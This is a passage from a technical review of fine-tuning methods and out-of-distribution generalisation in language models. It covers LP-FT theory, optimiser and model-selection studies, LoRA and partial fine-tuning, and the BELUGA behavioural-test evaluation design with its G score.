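All of these scores depend on how the researchers chose the settings and when to stop training. A developer without data from the new source cannot choose these by checking what works best there.

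Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing the model. They built DomainBed, which runs nine methods on seven image datasets under three such rules, and found that carefully implemented standard training matched the best specialised methods. Shi and colleagues later added Fish to this comparison, choosing every model by its accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Averaged over the seven datasets, standard training scored 67.0%, IRM 66.0%, group DRO 65.5% and Fish 67.1%. Calculated from the individual dataset scores, Fish's lead over standard training is 0.04 points.

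One of the seven datasets is a version of the coloured digits task, on which IRM had its best-known success. IRM scored 51.8% on this version and standard training scored 52.0%. The models that score best on held-out training data tend to be those that rely most on colour, but colour's link with the label reverses in the test domain. Choosing a model by that score therefore picks the wrong one, even if a good one is among the candidates.

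Koh and colleagues chose models using a separate validation set from domains outside the training data, such as reviews by 1,334 people who appear in neither the training nor the test data. On Amazon reviews, standard fine-tuning scored 53.8% on unseen reviewers whether the validation data came from new reviewers or from those in the training data. On the tumour dataset, validating on a hospital outside the training data gave 70.3% on the test hospital, compared with 65.8% when validating on the training hospitals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite, that validation data from the training domains led to better choices. Koh and colleagues suggest that this may be because DomainBed has fewer domains, which can differ greatly from one another, as cartoons do from photographs. Performance in one unfamiliar domain may then be a poor predictor of performance in another.

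The settings in WILDS may have favoured standard training, because Koh and colleagues generally tuned the learning rate and similar settings for standard training and reused them for the other methods. For IRM they then tried four values of the penalty weight $\lambda$, from 1 to 1,000, and for group DRO they kept the default step size for the group weights. On both text datasets the search for IRM selected $\lambda = 1$, the weakest of the four, so the validation data gave no sign that a stronger penalty would help. The WILDS results for text therefore describe IRM with a very weak penalty, far below the weight of 10,000 in the NLI experiments of Dranker and colleagues.

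### The choice of optimiser

Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, varied the optimiser, which most comparisons keep fixed. They trained over 20,000 models with five optimisers on DomainBed, on a test of image backgrounds, and on the Amazon and CivilComments datasets. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its two variants with momentum use the same learning rate for every weight. Adam and RMSProp are adaptive, meaning they use a larger learning rate for weights whose recent gradients have been small.

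Adaptive and non-adaptive optimisers did about equally well on data like the training data, but on shifted data the best adaptive model did worse than the best non-adaptive one in 10 of 12 tasks. When Naganuma and colleagues compared models with the same in-distribution accuracy, the non-adaptive ones did better on shifted data in 11 of the 12. They searched many settings for each optimiser, but limited Adam's to the range in which it remains adaptive, because with extreme settings it turns into SGD with momentum. IRM's results were so similar to those of standard training that they report mainly the standard training results.

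Most of the 12 tasks involve images, so this is weaker evidence for text. Still, Koh and colleagues trained their standard models in both tables above with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Changing the optimiser requires no environment labels or new objective, but the tables don't show how a standard model trained with SGD would have compared.

Naganuma and colleagues also plotted accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on shifted data. On some datasets the two rose together, but for text models trained with Adam, further gains on familiar data brought little improvement on shifted data. Accuracy on familiar validation data is therefore a poor guide to which well-trained text model will do best on a new source.

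## Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), from image models to language models

IRM, group DRO and Fish, like standard fine-tuning, start from a pretrained network with a randomly initialised final layer. LP-FT instead trains the final layer alone on frozen features (linear probing) before fine-tuning the whole model. Practitioners already used these two steps as a rule of thumb when Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, gave a reason to expect better results on shifted data. They argue that a random final layer damages the pretrained features while it is still learning the task, and that training it first avoids most of the damage.

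### Feature distortion

Their analysis uses a simplified network that contains only linear steps. A matrix $B$, which stands for the pretrained part, turns an input $x$ into $k$ features. A vector $v$, the final layer, combines the features into one number, the prediction $v^\top B x$. If the correct answer is $y$ and the loss is the squared error, the gradient that reaches the pretrained part is

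$$\nabla_B \,(v^\top B x - y)^2 = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\; v\, x^\top$$

The factor in brackets is the prediction error. A random final layer makes large errors, so the early gradients can be large even when the features are already good.

Because of the factor $x^\top$, updates to $B$ change features only along directions that occur in the training inputs. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input $x$, then $x^\top u = 0$ and $Bu$ keeps its pretrained value. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. The final layer adapts to the changed features, but an out-of-distribution input may depend on the unchanged ones.

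### An example with two directions

Suppose a network must predict $2x_1 + 2x_2$ from two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It computes one feature, $b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$, and its final layer multiplies that feature by a single number, $v$. Pretraining has already found the right feature, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the right value of $v$ is 2. The only training input is $(1, 0)$ and the test input is $(0, 1)$. The correct answer for both is 2. Since $x_2$ is zero in training, $b_2$ stays at 1, and the prediction for the test input always equals $v$.

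Linear probing keeps $b_1$ at 1 and raises $v$ until the training prediction is right, which happens at $v = 2$. The test prediction is then also right.

In each small step of fine-tuning, $v$ changes in proportion to $b_1$ and $b_1$ changes in proportion to $v$, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays constant. If $v$ starts at 0, the constant is −1, and $b_1 = \sqrt{1 + v^2}$ throughout training.

| Stage | $v$ | $b_1$ | Prediction for (1, 0), correct answer 2 | Prediction for (0, 1), correct answer 2 |
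|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of fine-tuning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| During fine-tuning | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| During fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| End of fine-tuning | 1.25 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Linear probing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| LP-FT | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Fine-tuning stops when the training error reaches zero. By then, changes in $b_1$ have removed part of the error that $v$ should have removed, so the test prediction is 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping earlier would make the prediction worse. If $v$ starts too high, at 5, training ends with $v = 4.92$ and $b_1 = 0.41$, so the test prediction is 4.92, which is also wrong. In LP-FT, the fine-tuning stage begins with zero training error, so the gradient is zero and the parameters do not change.

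Linear probing does so well here because the pretrained feature is perfect. If $b_2$ were 1.2 and the training data contained both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, no single $v$ would fit both points, and the best compromise, $v = 1.80$, would predict 1.80 and 2.16. Fine-tuning could correct the feature and fit both exactly, which is why it usually does better in-distribution.

### The theorem and its conditions

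Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for regression with squared error and very small training steps. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error $L_{\text{ood}}$ of fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)} \left( \frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min(\varphi,\; \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1 + \lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon \right)$$

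The vector $w_\star$ contains the true weights on the inputs, $(2, 2)$ in the example. The number $\epsilon$ measures how far the pretrained features are from ideal ones. The quantity $\varphi$ measures the mismatch between the final layer's starting value $v_0$ and its ideal value $v_\star$, with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the shifted inputs, and its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$, is positive if those inputs vary in every direction. The cosine compares $R_0$, the directions the pretrained features use, with $S^\perp$, the directions absent from the training inputs.

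The theorem requires three things of the data and features:

- The training inputs must leave many directions uncovered. If inputs have $d$ dimensions and the training data span $m$ of them, $m$ must be smaller than $d - k$.
- The shifted data must include some of the uncovered directions.
- The cosine must be positive, which means that no combination of the pretrained features depends only on directions present in training.

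The bound holds throughout training. The features stay fixed in directions that the training data doesn't cover, so predictions there are right only if $v$ gets close to $v_\star$. But $v$ and the features change together, and by the time $v$ is that close, the features have changed enough to make predictions wrong in the directions the data does cover.

The minus sign in front of $\epsilon$ is there because two errors can cancel. If $b_2$ had been 1.6 in the example, linear probing would have predicted 3.2 for the test input, and fine-tuning, with $v = 1.25$, would have happened to predict the right answer, 2.0. Kumar and colleagues consider this very unlikely but could not rule it out in the proof.

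The bound is also weak for networks with many features. With $k = 768$, as in the smaller BERT, true weights of length one and $v_0 = 0$, the term before $\epsilon$ is at most 0.009, so the theorem gives no information unless the pretrained features are almost perfect. The theorem shows that fine-tuning has some error where linear probing could have none, but not that the error is large.

The paper also shows that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of linear probing's out-of-distribution error to fine-tuning's tends to zero. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning almost always has the lower in-distribution error. The proof for LP-FT covers only perfect features, where LP-FT has zero out-of-distribution error at every step, as does linear probing alone. Real pretrained features are always imperfect, so the case for using LP-FT in practice depends on experiments.

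### Results on images

Kumar and colleagues ran the three procedures on six image datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. For ImageNet, they used a vision transformer from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. For the other datasets, they used a ResNet-50, a smaller convolutional network. They chose settings by in-distribution validation accuracy and used the shifted data only for the final test.

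| Method | In-distribution accuracy, average of 6 datasets | Out-of-distribution accuracy, average of 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On average, full fine-tuning scored 2.2 points higher than linear probing on familiar images but 6.9 points lower on shifted ones. LP-FT had a higher average than either method on both kinds of image. One dataset, DomainNet, accounts for 2.4 of the 6.9 points. There, the model was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, and fine-tuning scored 55.5% while linear probing scored 79.7%.

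The exceptions fit the theory. Linear probing did worse than fine-tuning on two of the ten shifted datasets, both built to resemble the original data closely. On one of them, CIFAR-10.1, linear probing scored 82.7%, fine-tuning 92.3% and LP-FT 93.5%. Feature quality also mattered. When the experiment on animal photographs used a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on shifted images and linear probing 66%. LP-FT was not always best either. On satellite images from familiar regions it scored 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for fine-tuning, and on one shifted dataset of everyday objects it scored 0.9 points below linear probing, within the margin of error.

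Fine-tuning still did worse than linear probing when it was stopped early. Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate that worked best on the shifted test data, an advantage no developer would have. Fine-tuning rose to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

They also measured how far the features moved during training. On the animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. The theory predicts this large reduction. It also predicts that fine-tuning will move the features of shifted images less, but they moved only 11% less, whereas in the linear model the features in untrained directions do not move at all. All inputs to a real network pass through the same weights, so training on some images changes the features of the others too.

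### Whether the premise holds for text

LP-FT should help most when a linear layer on frozen features already does well on shifted data. That was true of most of the image datasets, but the evidence for text is weaker. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Matthew Peters and colleagues, in which linear probing did better than fine-tuning with ELMo, an older language model, but worse with BERT. The BERT result fits the warning from BERT's developers, mentioned earlier, about using the vector $C$ before fine-tuning.

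*Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head* (2022) raises the same problem. It reports that random final layers were still by far the most common choice in language processing. However, training the final layer alone may not produce a good enough one when the pretraining task differs greatly from the new task, as guessing hidden words does from judging whether one sentence implies another. The paper proposes getting the final layer from parameter-efficient tuning, which also trains a small number of weights inside the network, and then starting full fine-tuning with that layer in place.

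Distortion does seem to occur in BERT. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers, and changes the representations of out-of-domain sentences less than those of familiar ones. Image features show the same pattern. They published this two years before the feature distortion theory, and took it as a sign that fine-tuning leaves room for better generalisation.

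### The size of the final layer

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, studied LP-FT on RoBERTa, the later model of BERT's type, in its smaller version. They used a first-order approximation of training, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which treats the network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. Let $V_0$ be the final layer when fine-tuning begins, $\phi(x)$ the features of an input, $f(x)$ the scores for the labels, and $\delta_i$ the difference between the correct label of training example $i$ and the predicted probabilities. With learning rate $\eta$, the changes after one pass through the data are

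$$\Delta\phi(x) \approx \eta \sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i, \qquad \Delta f(x) \approx \eta \sum_i \big( P(x, x_i) + V_0\, \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \big)\, \delta_i$$

The term $\Theta(x, x_i)$ describes how a step on example $i$ moves the features of $x$, and $P$ is the part of the change that comes from updating the final layer alone.

The starting layer $V_0$ appears once in the formula for the features and twice in the formula for the scores. Doubling $V_0$ makes a step move the features twice as far and makes the effect of that movement on the scores four times as large, so the same change in the scores needs only half as much movement in the features. This is a second reason for small feature changes, in addition to the one Kumar and colleagues gave, which corresponds to a small $\delta_i$ after linear probing.

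Linear probing greatly increases the norm (size) of the final layer. Once most examples are classified correctly, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss further, and probing has no other way to improve because it cannot change the features. On a set of Amazon reviews, the norm grew from 0.95 to 120 during probing but stayed at 0.95 during standard fine-tuning. The features of the reviews then moved by 2.3 under LP-FT and by 19.4 under standard fine-tuning.

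Tomihari and Sato tested the explanation by rescaling the final layer by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning. Larger factors almost always led to smaller feature changes. The learning rate is another cause, because tuning on the Amazon reviews gave a rate of $10^{-6}$ for LP-FT and $10^{-5}$ for standard fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato acknowledge that the theory describes a single epoch and that the approximation may not capture all of training.

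### Shifted sentiment data

Smaller feature changes matter to a developer only if they improve predictions. Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa on 3,000 Amazon reviews with three sentiment labels. They tested it on 1,000 other Amazon reviews and on 1,000 examples each from DynaSent, SemEval (tweets) and SST-5 (film reviews). The table shows average accuracy over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. It includes LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices.

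| Method | Amazon (in-distribution) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0% (0.0) | 42.7% (0.1) | 50.0% (0.0) | 56.8% (0.1) |
| Standard fine-tuning | 88.7% (1.6) | 44.3% (1.1) | 52.2% (1.8) | 72.5% (1.3) |
| LP-FT | 88.9% (1.0) | 45.4% (0.8) | 52.0% (2.7) | 73.8% (1.1) |
| LoRA | 86.1% (2.2) | 46.7% (1.7) | 55.3% (2.9) | 72.9% (1.8) |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 88.2% (2.0) | 43.4% (1.5) | 48.8% (3.2) | 72.3% (1.3) |

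LP-FT gained 1.1 points over standard fine-tuning on DynaSent and 1.3 on SST-5, and lost 0.2 on SemEval. The average gain over these three shifted sets is 0.7 points, compared with 9.6 on the image datasets. The DynaSent and SST-5 gains are each a little under two standard errors, so they may be real, but five seeds and one training source are not enough to be sure. Tomihari and Sato conclude that LP-FT surpasses standard fine-tuning in robustness, a stronger claim than these results support.

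The linear probing row shows why the results on text differ from those on images. Linear probing usually beat fine-tuning on shifted image data, but here it was worse on all three shifted sets, by 15.7 points on SST-5. RoBERTa's frozen features are not good enough for this task, so LP-FT has fewer useful features to preserve.

Standard fine-tuning moved the features of the shifted texts almost as far as those of the Amazon reviews, by 16.8 to 18.4 compared with 19.4. LP-FT reduced this to between 1.9 and 2.5, so it had the predicted effect on the features without a matching effect on accuracy. In Tomihari and Sato's measurements, LP-FT separated the classes better than standard fine-tuning on DynaSent but worse on the other two shifted datasets, although they state that it separates them better on shifted data.

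Results on data similar to the training data were also mixed. On eight standard language tasks, LP-FT scored higher than standard fine-tuning on five, lower on two and the same on one. The clearest gain was on SST-2, another set of film reviews, where accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.5%. The largest gain was 3.2 points on CB, an inference task, but CB has 57 test examples, so the gain amounts to about two examples. On sentences from medical abstracts, the two methods differed by less than 0.1 points.

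### Confidence and calibration

A much larger final layer produces more extreme scores and therefore more confident predictions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Tomihari and Sato sorted predictions into 15 bands by confidence and measured the average and largest gaps between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

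LP-FT had a larger average gap than standard fine-tuning on six of the eight tasks, though on several the difference was under one point. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average gap was 18.9 points for LP-FT and 13.6 for standard fine-tuning. The gap in the worst band was often much larger. On SST-2 it was 74.9 points after LP-FT and 49.2 after standard fine-tuning.

Temperature scaling mostly repairs this. It divides all the scores by one number, fitted on validation data, which lowers the confidence without changing any predicted label. On BoolQ it cut the average gap to 2.4 points for LP-FT and 1.8 for standard fine-tuning. After scaling, each method had the smaller gap on four of the eight tasks. These measurements all used test data from the same source as the validation data. The fitted temperature may be wrong for text from a new source, and the experiment did not measure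 calibration on the shifted sentiment sets.

### Comparison with LoRA

Without linear probing, LoRA had the best accuracy on two of the three shifted sets, beating standard fine-tuning by 2.4 points on DynaSent and 3.1 on SemEval. It was 2.6 points less accurate than standard fine-tuning on the Amazon reviews. Linear probing first lowered LoRA's accuracy on all three shifted sets, by 6.5 points on SemEval.

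Probing did make LoRA more reliable on some ordinary tasks. On SST-2, LoRA alone scored 50.92% in all five runs, which suggests that the model gave every example the same label. After linear probing, LoRA reached 94.2%. The same thing happened on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task.

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + MA$ and trains only $M$ and $A$, two thin matrices with inner dimension $r$. Tomihari and Sato prove, for the linear model, that LoRA's training behaves like standard fine-tuning with the contribution of feature changes multiplied by a constant. This fits the idea that LoRA is a gentler form of fine-tuning. The result holds with probability at least $1 - 4\exp(-(\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^3)r/4)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. This bound is negative for every $\varepsilon$ when $r$ is below 38, so it guarantees nothing at the $r = 8$ they used. Their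 measurements on RoBERTa, which showed similar structure in the two kinds of training, support the claim better than the theorem does.

### Fine-tuning only part of the model

LoRA is one of several methods that protect pretrained features by limiting what training can change. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a contribution to a workshop on transfer learning for language processing, generally recommends tuning only prefixes (trainable vectors placed before the input), linear probes or embedding layers, or using LP-FT. It mentions BERT as an example of a model that people fine-tune, but its abstract reports no results on text.

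*Raise a Child in Large Language Model* (2021) tests partial fine-tuning on text with Child-Tuning, which updates a subset of the weights and blocks the gradients of the others. The paper trained BERT-large on 5,000 examples from MultiNLI or SNLI, then tested it on other inference datasets and on pairs of questions. The better of two versions raised average accuracy over standard fine-tuning by up to 1.53 points when the training data came from MultiNLI, and by 0.81 when they came from SNLI. These gains are about as small as those of LP-FT on the sentiment data.

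The best layers to tune may depend on the shift. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* found that tuning a chosen subset of layers matched or beat common approaches on seven real-world tasks. For corrupted images, the best choice was the first few layers, which linear probing freezes. Blurring a photograph changes the low-level signal but not the meaning of the higher features, so the early layers are the ones that need to adapt.

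Some partial fine-tuning also uses labelled data from the new source, which makes the problem easier. *Quantifying and Alleviating Distribution Shifts in Foundation Models on Review Classification* found that accuracy fell by 20 to 40% when BERT, T5 or Jurassic-I moved to reviews from another industry or product sector. Its remedy was to fine-tune only the model's last layer on the new distribution. This resembles the last-layer retraining described earlier for group shifts, and it helps only after the developer has labelled examples of the shift.

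### Reusing the word-prediction layer

Language models already have a trained final layer, the one that predicts words. A developer can use it as the classifier by turning each input into a fill-in-the-blank text, such as "The movie was not good. It was ___", and comparing the scores for "great" and "terrible". If $h$ is the network's vector at the blank, $u_w$ the pretrained weights for the word $w$, and $w(y)$ the word that stands for label $y$, then

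$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_{w(y)})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(h \cdot u_{w(y')})}$$

This formula contains no random weights. Pretraining fitted $u_w$ and the features to each other, so before any fine-tuning the model probably prefers the right word more often than not. In the theorem's terms, the starting mismatch $\varphi$ is small. In the two-direction example, if $v$ starts at 1.8 instead of 0, fine-tuning ends with a test prediction of 1.85, close to the correct 2, and a separate probing stage has little left to gain. Kumar and colleagues suggest the same shortcut for CLIP, whose text encoder can supply a classifier without training.

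However, the theorem depends on the mismatch, and a layer can be mismatched without being random. Suppose a developer asks the model to answer "terrible" for positive reviews and "great" for negative ones. In the example, this means starting with $v = -2$. Fine-tuning then ends with $v = -2$ and $b_1 = -1$. The training prediction is 2, which is correct, but the test prediction is −2, the opposite of the right answer. Real networks have more features and can find better solutions, but the example suggests that reusing the word-prediction layer protects the features only if the label words suit the task.

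Prompt-based fine-tuning, the fill-in-the-blank approach, has done better than standard fine-tuning on shifted data. *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?* (2023) compared the two on eleven tasks about arguments, such as recognising an argument's stance. Standard fine-tuning had lower F1 scores on shifted data than on familiar data, and its results varied more between seeds. The size of the improvement from prompt-based fine-tuning depended on the pretrained model, and gaps remained for both methods where the labels differed between training and test. The comparison doesn't show that the gain comes from the final layer alone, because the prompt also adds words that describe the task.

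### Linear knowledge before fine-tuning

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, study a condition close to the one behind LP-FT, which is that good linear features exist before training. They took facts a model had already learned, such as the continent of each place, and gave each continent an arbitrary animal name. They then fine-tuned the model to match some places with their continent's animal (for example, "Paris" with "crab", the animal for Europe) and tested whether it gave the right animal for places left out of fine-tuning, such as Munich.

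Before fine-tuning, they trained a linear probe to read the original fact from the model's internal representation of the place. Across 70 kinds of fact, the probe's accuracy correlated with generalisation to new places at between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for four other explanations, including how well the model could recall the fact. When the fine-tuned models were wrong, 21.5% of their answers were among the probe's top three, compared with 8.8% expected by chance.

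This supports the view that fine-tuning builds on features a linear layer can already read, and does so in models far larger than BERT. It does not test LP-FT, because Mehri and Schütze used the probe only for measurement and never as a starting point for training. They fine-tuned all the weights through the word-prediction layer, without a new random layer, and did not compare this with any other way of fine-tuning. The new places also came from the same kinds of fact as the training places, so the test involved new examples and a new wording but no change of source. The animal names resemble the mismatched case above, since nothing in pretraining links "crab" to Europe. Training only the output weights for those names before the rest of the model would show whether the order of training matters there.

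## The design of a head-to-head test on unseen behavioural cases

Luz de Araujo and Roth compared all four methods using BELUGA (Behavioural Learning Unified Generalisation Analysis), a procedure that trains a model on some kinds of behavioural test case and tests it on others. They also included two common forms of regularisation, a stronger L2 penalty and more dropout. The design grew out of a smaller study of hate speech.

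### The HateCheck study

Researchers built suites of behavioural test cases to find a model's weaknesses. If the model is then trained on the cases it failed, a high score may mean only that it has learnt the tests.

In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) examined this risk with HateCheck, a test suite by Paul Röttger and colleagues. Its 3,728 test cases cover 29 functionalities, grouped into 11 broader classes such as negation and slur usage. Eighteen functionalities cover forms of hate speech, and the other 11 cover harmless text that resembles it, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on one of two sets of tweets, then on part of HateCheck. They repeated the second step, leaving out a different functionality, class or targeted identity group each time.

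When the second step covered every functionality, the model classified over 99% of new HateCheck cases correctly. *Specification overfitting in NLP systems* (Luz de Araujo, 2025) reports that accuracy rose by about 25 points on identity groups left out of training and by about 10 points on functionalities left out. Identity groups were probably easier because they all shared the same sentence templates, with only the group's name changed. Accuracy on held-out classes fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant with either set of tweets (p = 0.72 and 0.17). The model also got worse at its original task, with macro F1 on ordinary tweets falling from 69.7 to 63.5 on one dataset and from 71.7 to 66.2 on the other.

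Part of the damage came from a shortcut in the suite. Five functionalities test unusual spellings, including one with spaces between the letters, and all their cases are hateful. Training on HateCheck cut the probability the model gave to the correct label, "non-hateful", from 98.5% to 1.4% for a harmless tweet that asked for a scholarship and was typed with spaces between the letters.

### Test types and their losses

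BELUGA uses three CheckList suites, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. Like HateCheck, they group test cases into functionalities and functionalities into classes. They have three types of test, whereas HateCheck has only labelled examples.

| Test type | Example | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality test (MFT) | "Are tigers heavier than computers?" and "What is heavier, computers or tigers?" | it labels the questions as duplicates |
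| Invariance test (INV) | "Hannah is a Christian model", with "Christian" changed to "Buddhist" | its prediction stays the same |
| Directional expectation test (DIR) | "I used to think" added in front of "this is an incredible food" | its confidence does not rise |

A case of the second or third type can have several altered versions of one text, and the model passes only if all of them meet the condition. These tests often have no correct label to train on, so Luz de Araujo and Roth gave each type its own loss. For an MFT it is the ordinary loss on the label. For an INV, let $\hat{y}_0$ be the predicted probabilities for the original text and $\hat{y}_i$ those for an altered version. The loss over the labels $k$ is

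$$\ell_{\text{INV}} = -\sum_{k} \hat{y}_0[k] \, \log \hat{y}_i[k]$$

If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the original sentence and 0.6 for the altered one, the loss is 0.55, compared with 0.33 if it gives 0.9 both times. The loss reaches zero only when the model gives the same label a probability of 1 for both sentences, so it rewards confidence as well as stability. A model that always gives "positive" a probability of 1 has a loss of zero on every invariance test.

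The loss for a DIR depends on what should happen to the prediction. When confidence should not rise, the error $\epsilon$ is the amount by which it does rise, or zero if it stays level or falls:

$$\epsilon = \max\big(0, \; \hat{y}_i[c^*] - \hat{y}_0[c^*]\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{DIR}} = -\log(1 - \epsilon)$$

Here $c^*$ is the label with the highest probability under the model for the original text. A rise from 0.80 to 0.95 gives $\epsilon = 0.15$ and a loss of 0.16.

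A model can learn little from this loss on the sentiment suite. The model trained only on ordinary data had an average confidence of 0.97 on the suite, and a prediction at that level can rise by at most 0.03, which gives a loss of at most 0.03. Luz de Araujo and Roth also object that the tests treat a model's confidence as a measure of sentiment strength. A model can be unsure because a sentence is ambiguous, even when the feeling in it is strong.

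### Three tasks

Each suite goes with a dataset of ordinary examples for the same task. Luz de Araujo and Roth used the smaller BERT for the first two tasks and the larger one for reading comprehension.

| Task | Ordinary data | Training / test examples | Score on ordinary data | Suite cases (MFT / INV / DIR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | SST-2 (film reviews) | 67,000 / 436 | Accuracy | 68,000 / 8,000 / 9,000 |
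| Paraphrase identification | Quora question pairs | 363,000 / 20,000 | Accuracy | 46,000 / 3,000 / 13,000 |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) | 87,000 / 5,000 | Share of answers that match exactly | 10,000 / 2,000 / none |

The official test labels were not public, so half of each dataset's validation set served as the test set. For film reviews this left 436 examples. At an accuracy of around 90%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so small losses on ordinary reviews are hard to detect.

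The suites differ from the ordinary data in more than the behaviours they test. The sentiment suite contains tweets about airlines and has a "neutral" label that SST-2 lacks. Luz de Araujo and Roth counted a prediction as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. In training they gave neutral cases a target probability of one half for each label, which let them keep the two-label classification layer learnt on the SST-2 reviews.

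In reading comprehension, a model answers by marking where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Changing "Chicago" to "Los Angeles" in "Paul travelled from Chicago to New York" shifts every later word by one position, so the positions that marked "New York" now mark "to New". The invariance loss for this task therefore compares only the words that appear in both versions.

### Four training configurations

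Luz de Araujo and Roth split each suite into training, validation and test parts, with cases from every functionality in all three. The four configurations differ in how they use the training part:

- IID uses only the ordinary data. This is the IID baseline described earlier.
- IID→T uses the ordinary data first and then the suite cases alone, as in the HateCheck study.
- IID+T uses a single mixture of ordinary data and suite cases.
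- IID→(IID+T) uses the ordinary data first and then the mixture.

IID→T is the most likely to make a model forget its task, because its second step includes no ordinary examples. IID→(IID+T) includes them in both steps. Eight ways of training on the suite data (plain fine-tuning and seven alternatives) and three configurations that use it give 24 combinations to compare with the IID baseline.

### Holding out functionalities, classes and test types

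For the "seen" test, Luz de Araujo and Roth train a model on all functionalities and test it on new cases of the same functionalities. For the harder tests, they hold out part of the suite, train the model on the rest and measure its pass rate on the held-out part. They repeat this until every functionality has been held out once.

The functionality test removes a single functionality from the training data, such as negated positive sentences, but the model may still train on other kinds of negation. The class test removes a whole class of functionalities, such as negation, so the model can use only what it learnt from unrelated ones. The test-type test removes all tests of one type, such as invariance tests.

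Removing more from training usually makes the test harder, but not always. In the paraphrase suite, one functionality covers relations where order does not matter, so "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates. Another covers relations where order matters, so "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not duplicates. Because the templates are nearly identical but the labels are opposite, a model trained on only one of these functionalities learns the wrong answer for the other. If the whole class is missing from training, the model never learns that misleading pattern.

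Luz de Araujo and Roth later applied the scheme to prompting in *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023). Their prompts included one instruction per functionality, such as a reminder that typos do not change the meaning of a question. They tested unseen functionalities by deleting the instruction that applied to the input, and unseen classes by deleting all the instructions for that class. Of the seven models tested, which ranged from 80 million parameters to ChatGPT, only those with about three billion parameters or more benefited on average. Overfitting to the functionalities in the prompt was a much smaller problem than in fine-tuning.

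### Computing a G score

The pass rate of a functionality is the share of its test cases on which the model behaves as expected. The suite score $s_T$ is the plain average of these pass rates, so a functionality with few cases counts as much as one with thousands. The G score combines it with the score on ordinary data, $s_{\text{iid}}$, by taking their harmonic mean:

$$G = \frac{2 \, s_T \, s_{\text{iid}}}{s_T + s_{\text{iid}}}$$

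The sentiment model trained only on film reviews classified 91.7% of ordinary reviews correctly. Its average pass rate on the suite, worked out from its published scores, was 60.5%. Its G score is therefore

$$G = \frac{2 \times 60.5 \times 91.7}{60.5 + 91.7} = 72.9$$

An ordinary average would be 76.1. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two scores, and it falls further below the average as the scores move apart. A reading model that passed every test but answered only 4% of ordinary questions correctly would have an average of 52 and a G score of 7.7.

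Each hold-out test has its own G score, with a different $s_T$ and, in principle, the same $s_{\text{iid}}$. The formula gives the ordinary data and the whole suite equal weight, but when one score is much lower, a change in that score affects G more. Starting from the sentiment baseline, one more point of average pass rate adds about 0.73 to G, while one more point of accuracy on reviews adds about 0.32. A method could lose two points on ordinary reviews for every point it gained on the suite and still raise G slightly, so a higher G score doesn't show that a method has preserved accuracy on the original task.

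### Fitting the methods to the test

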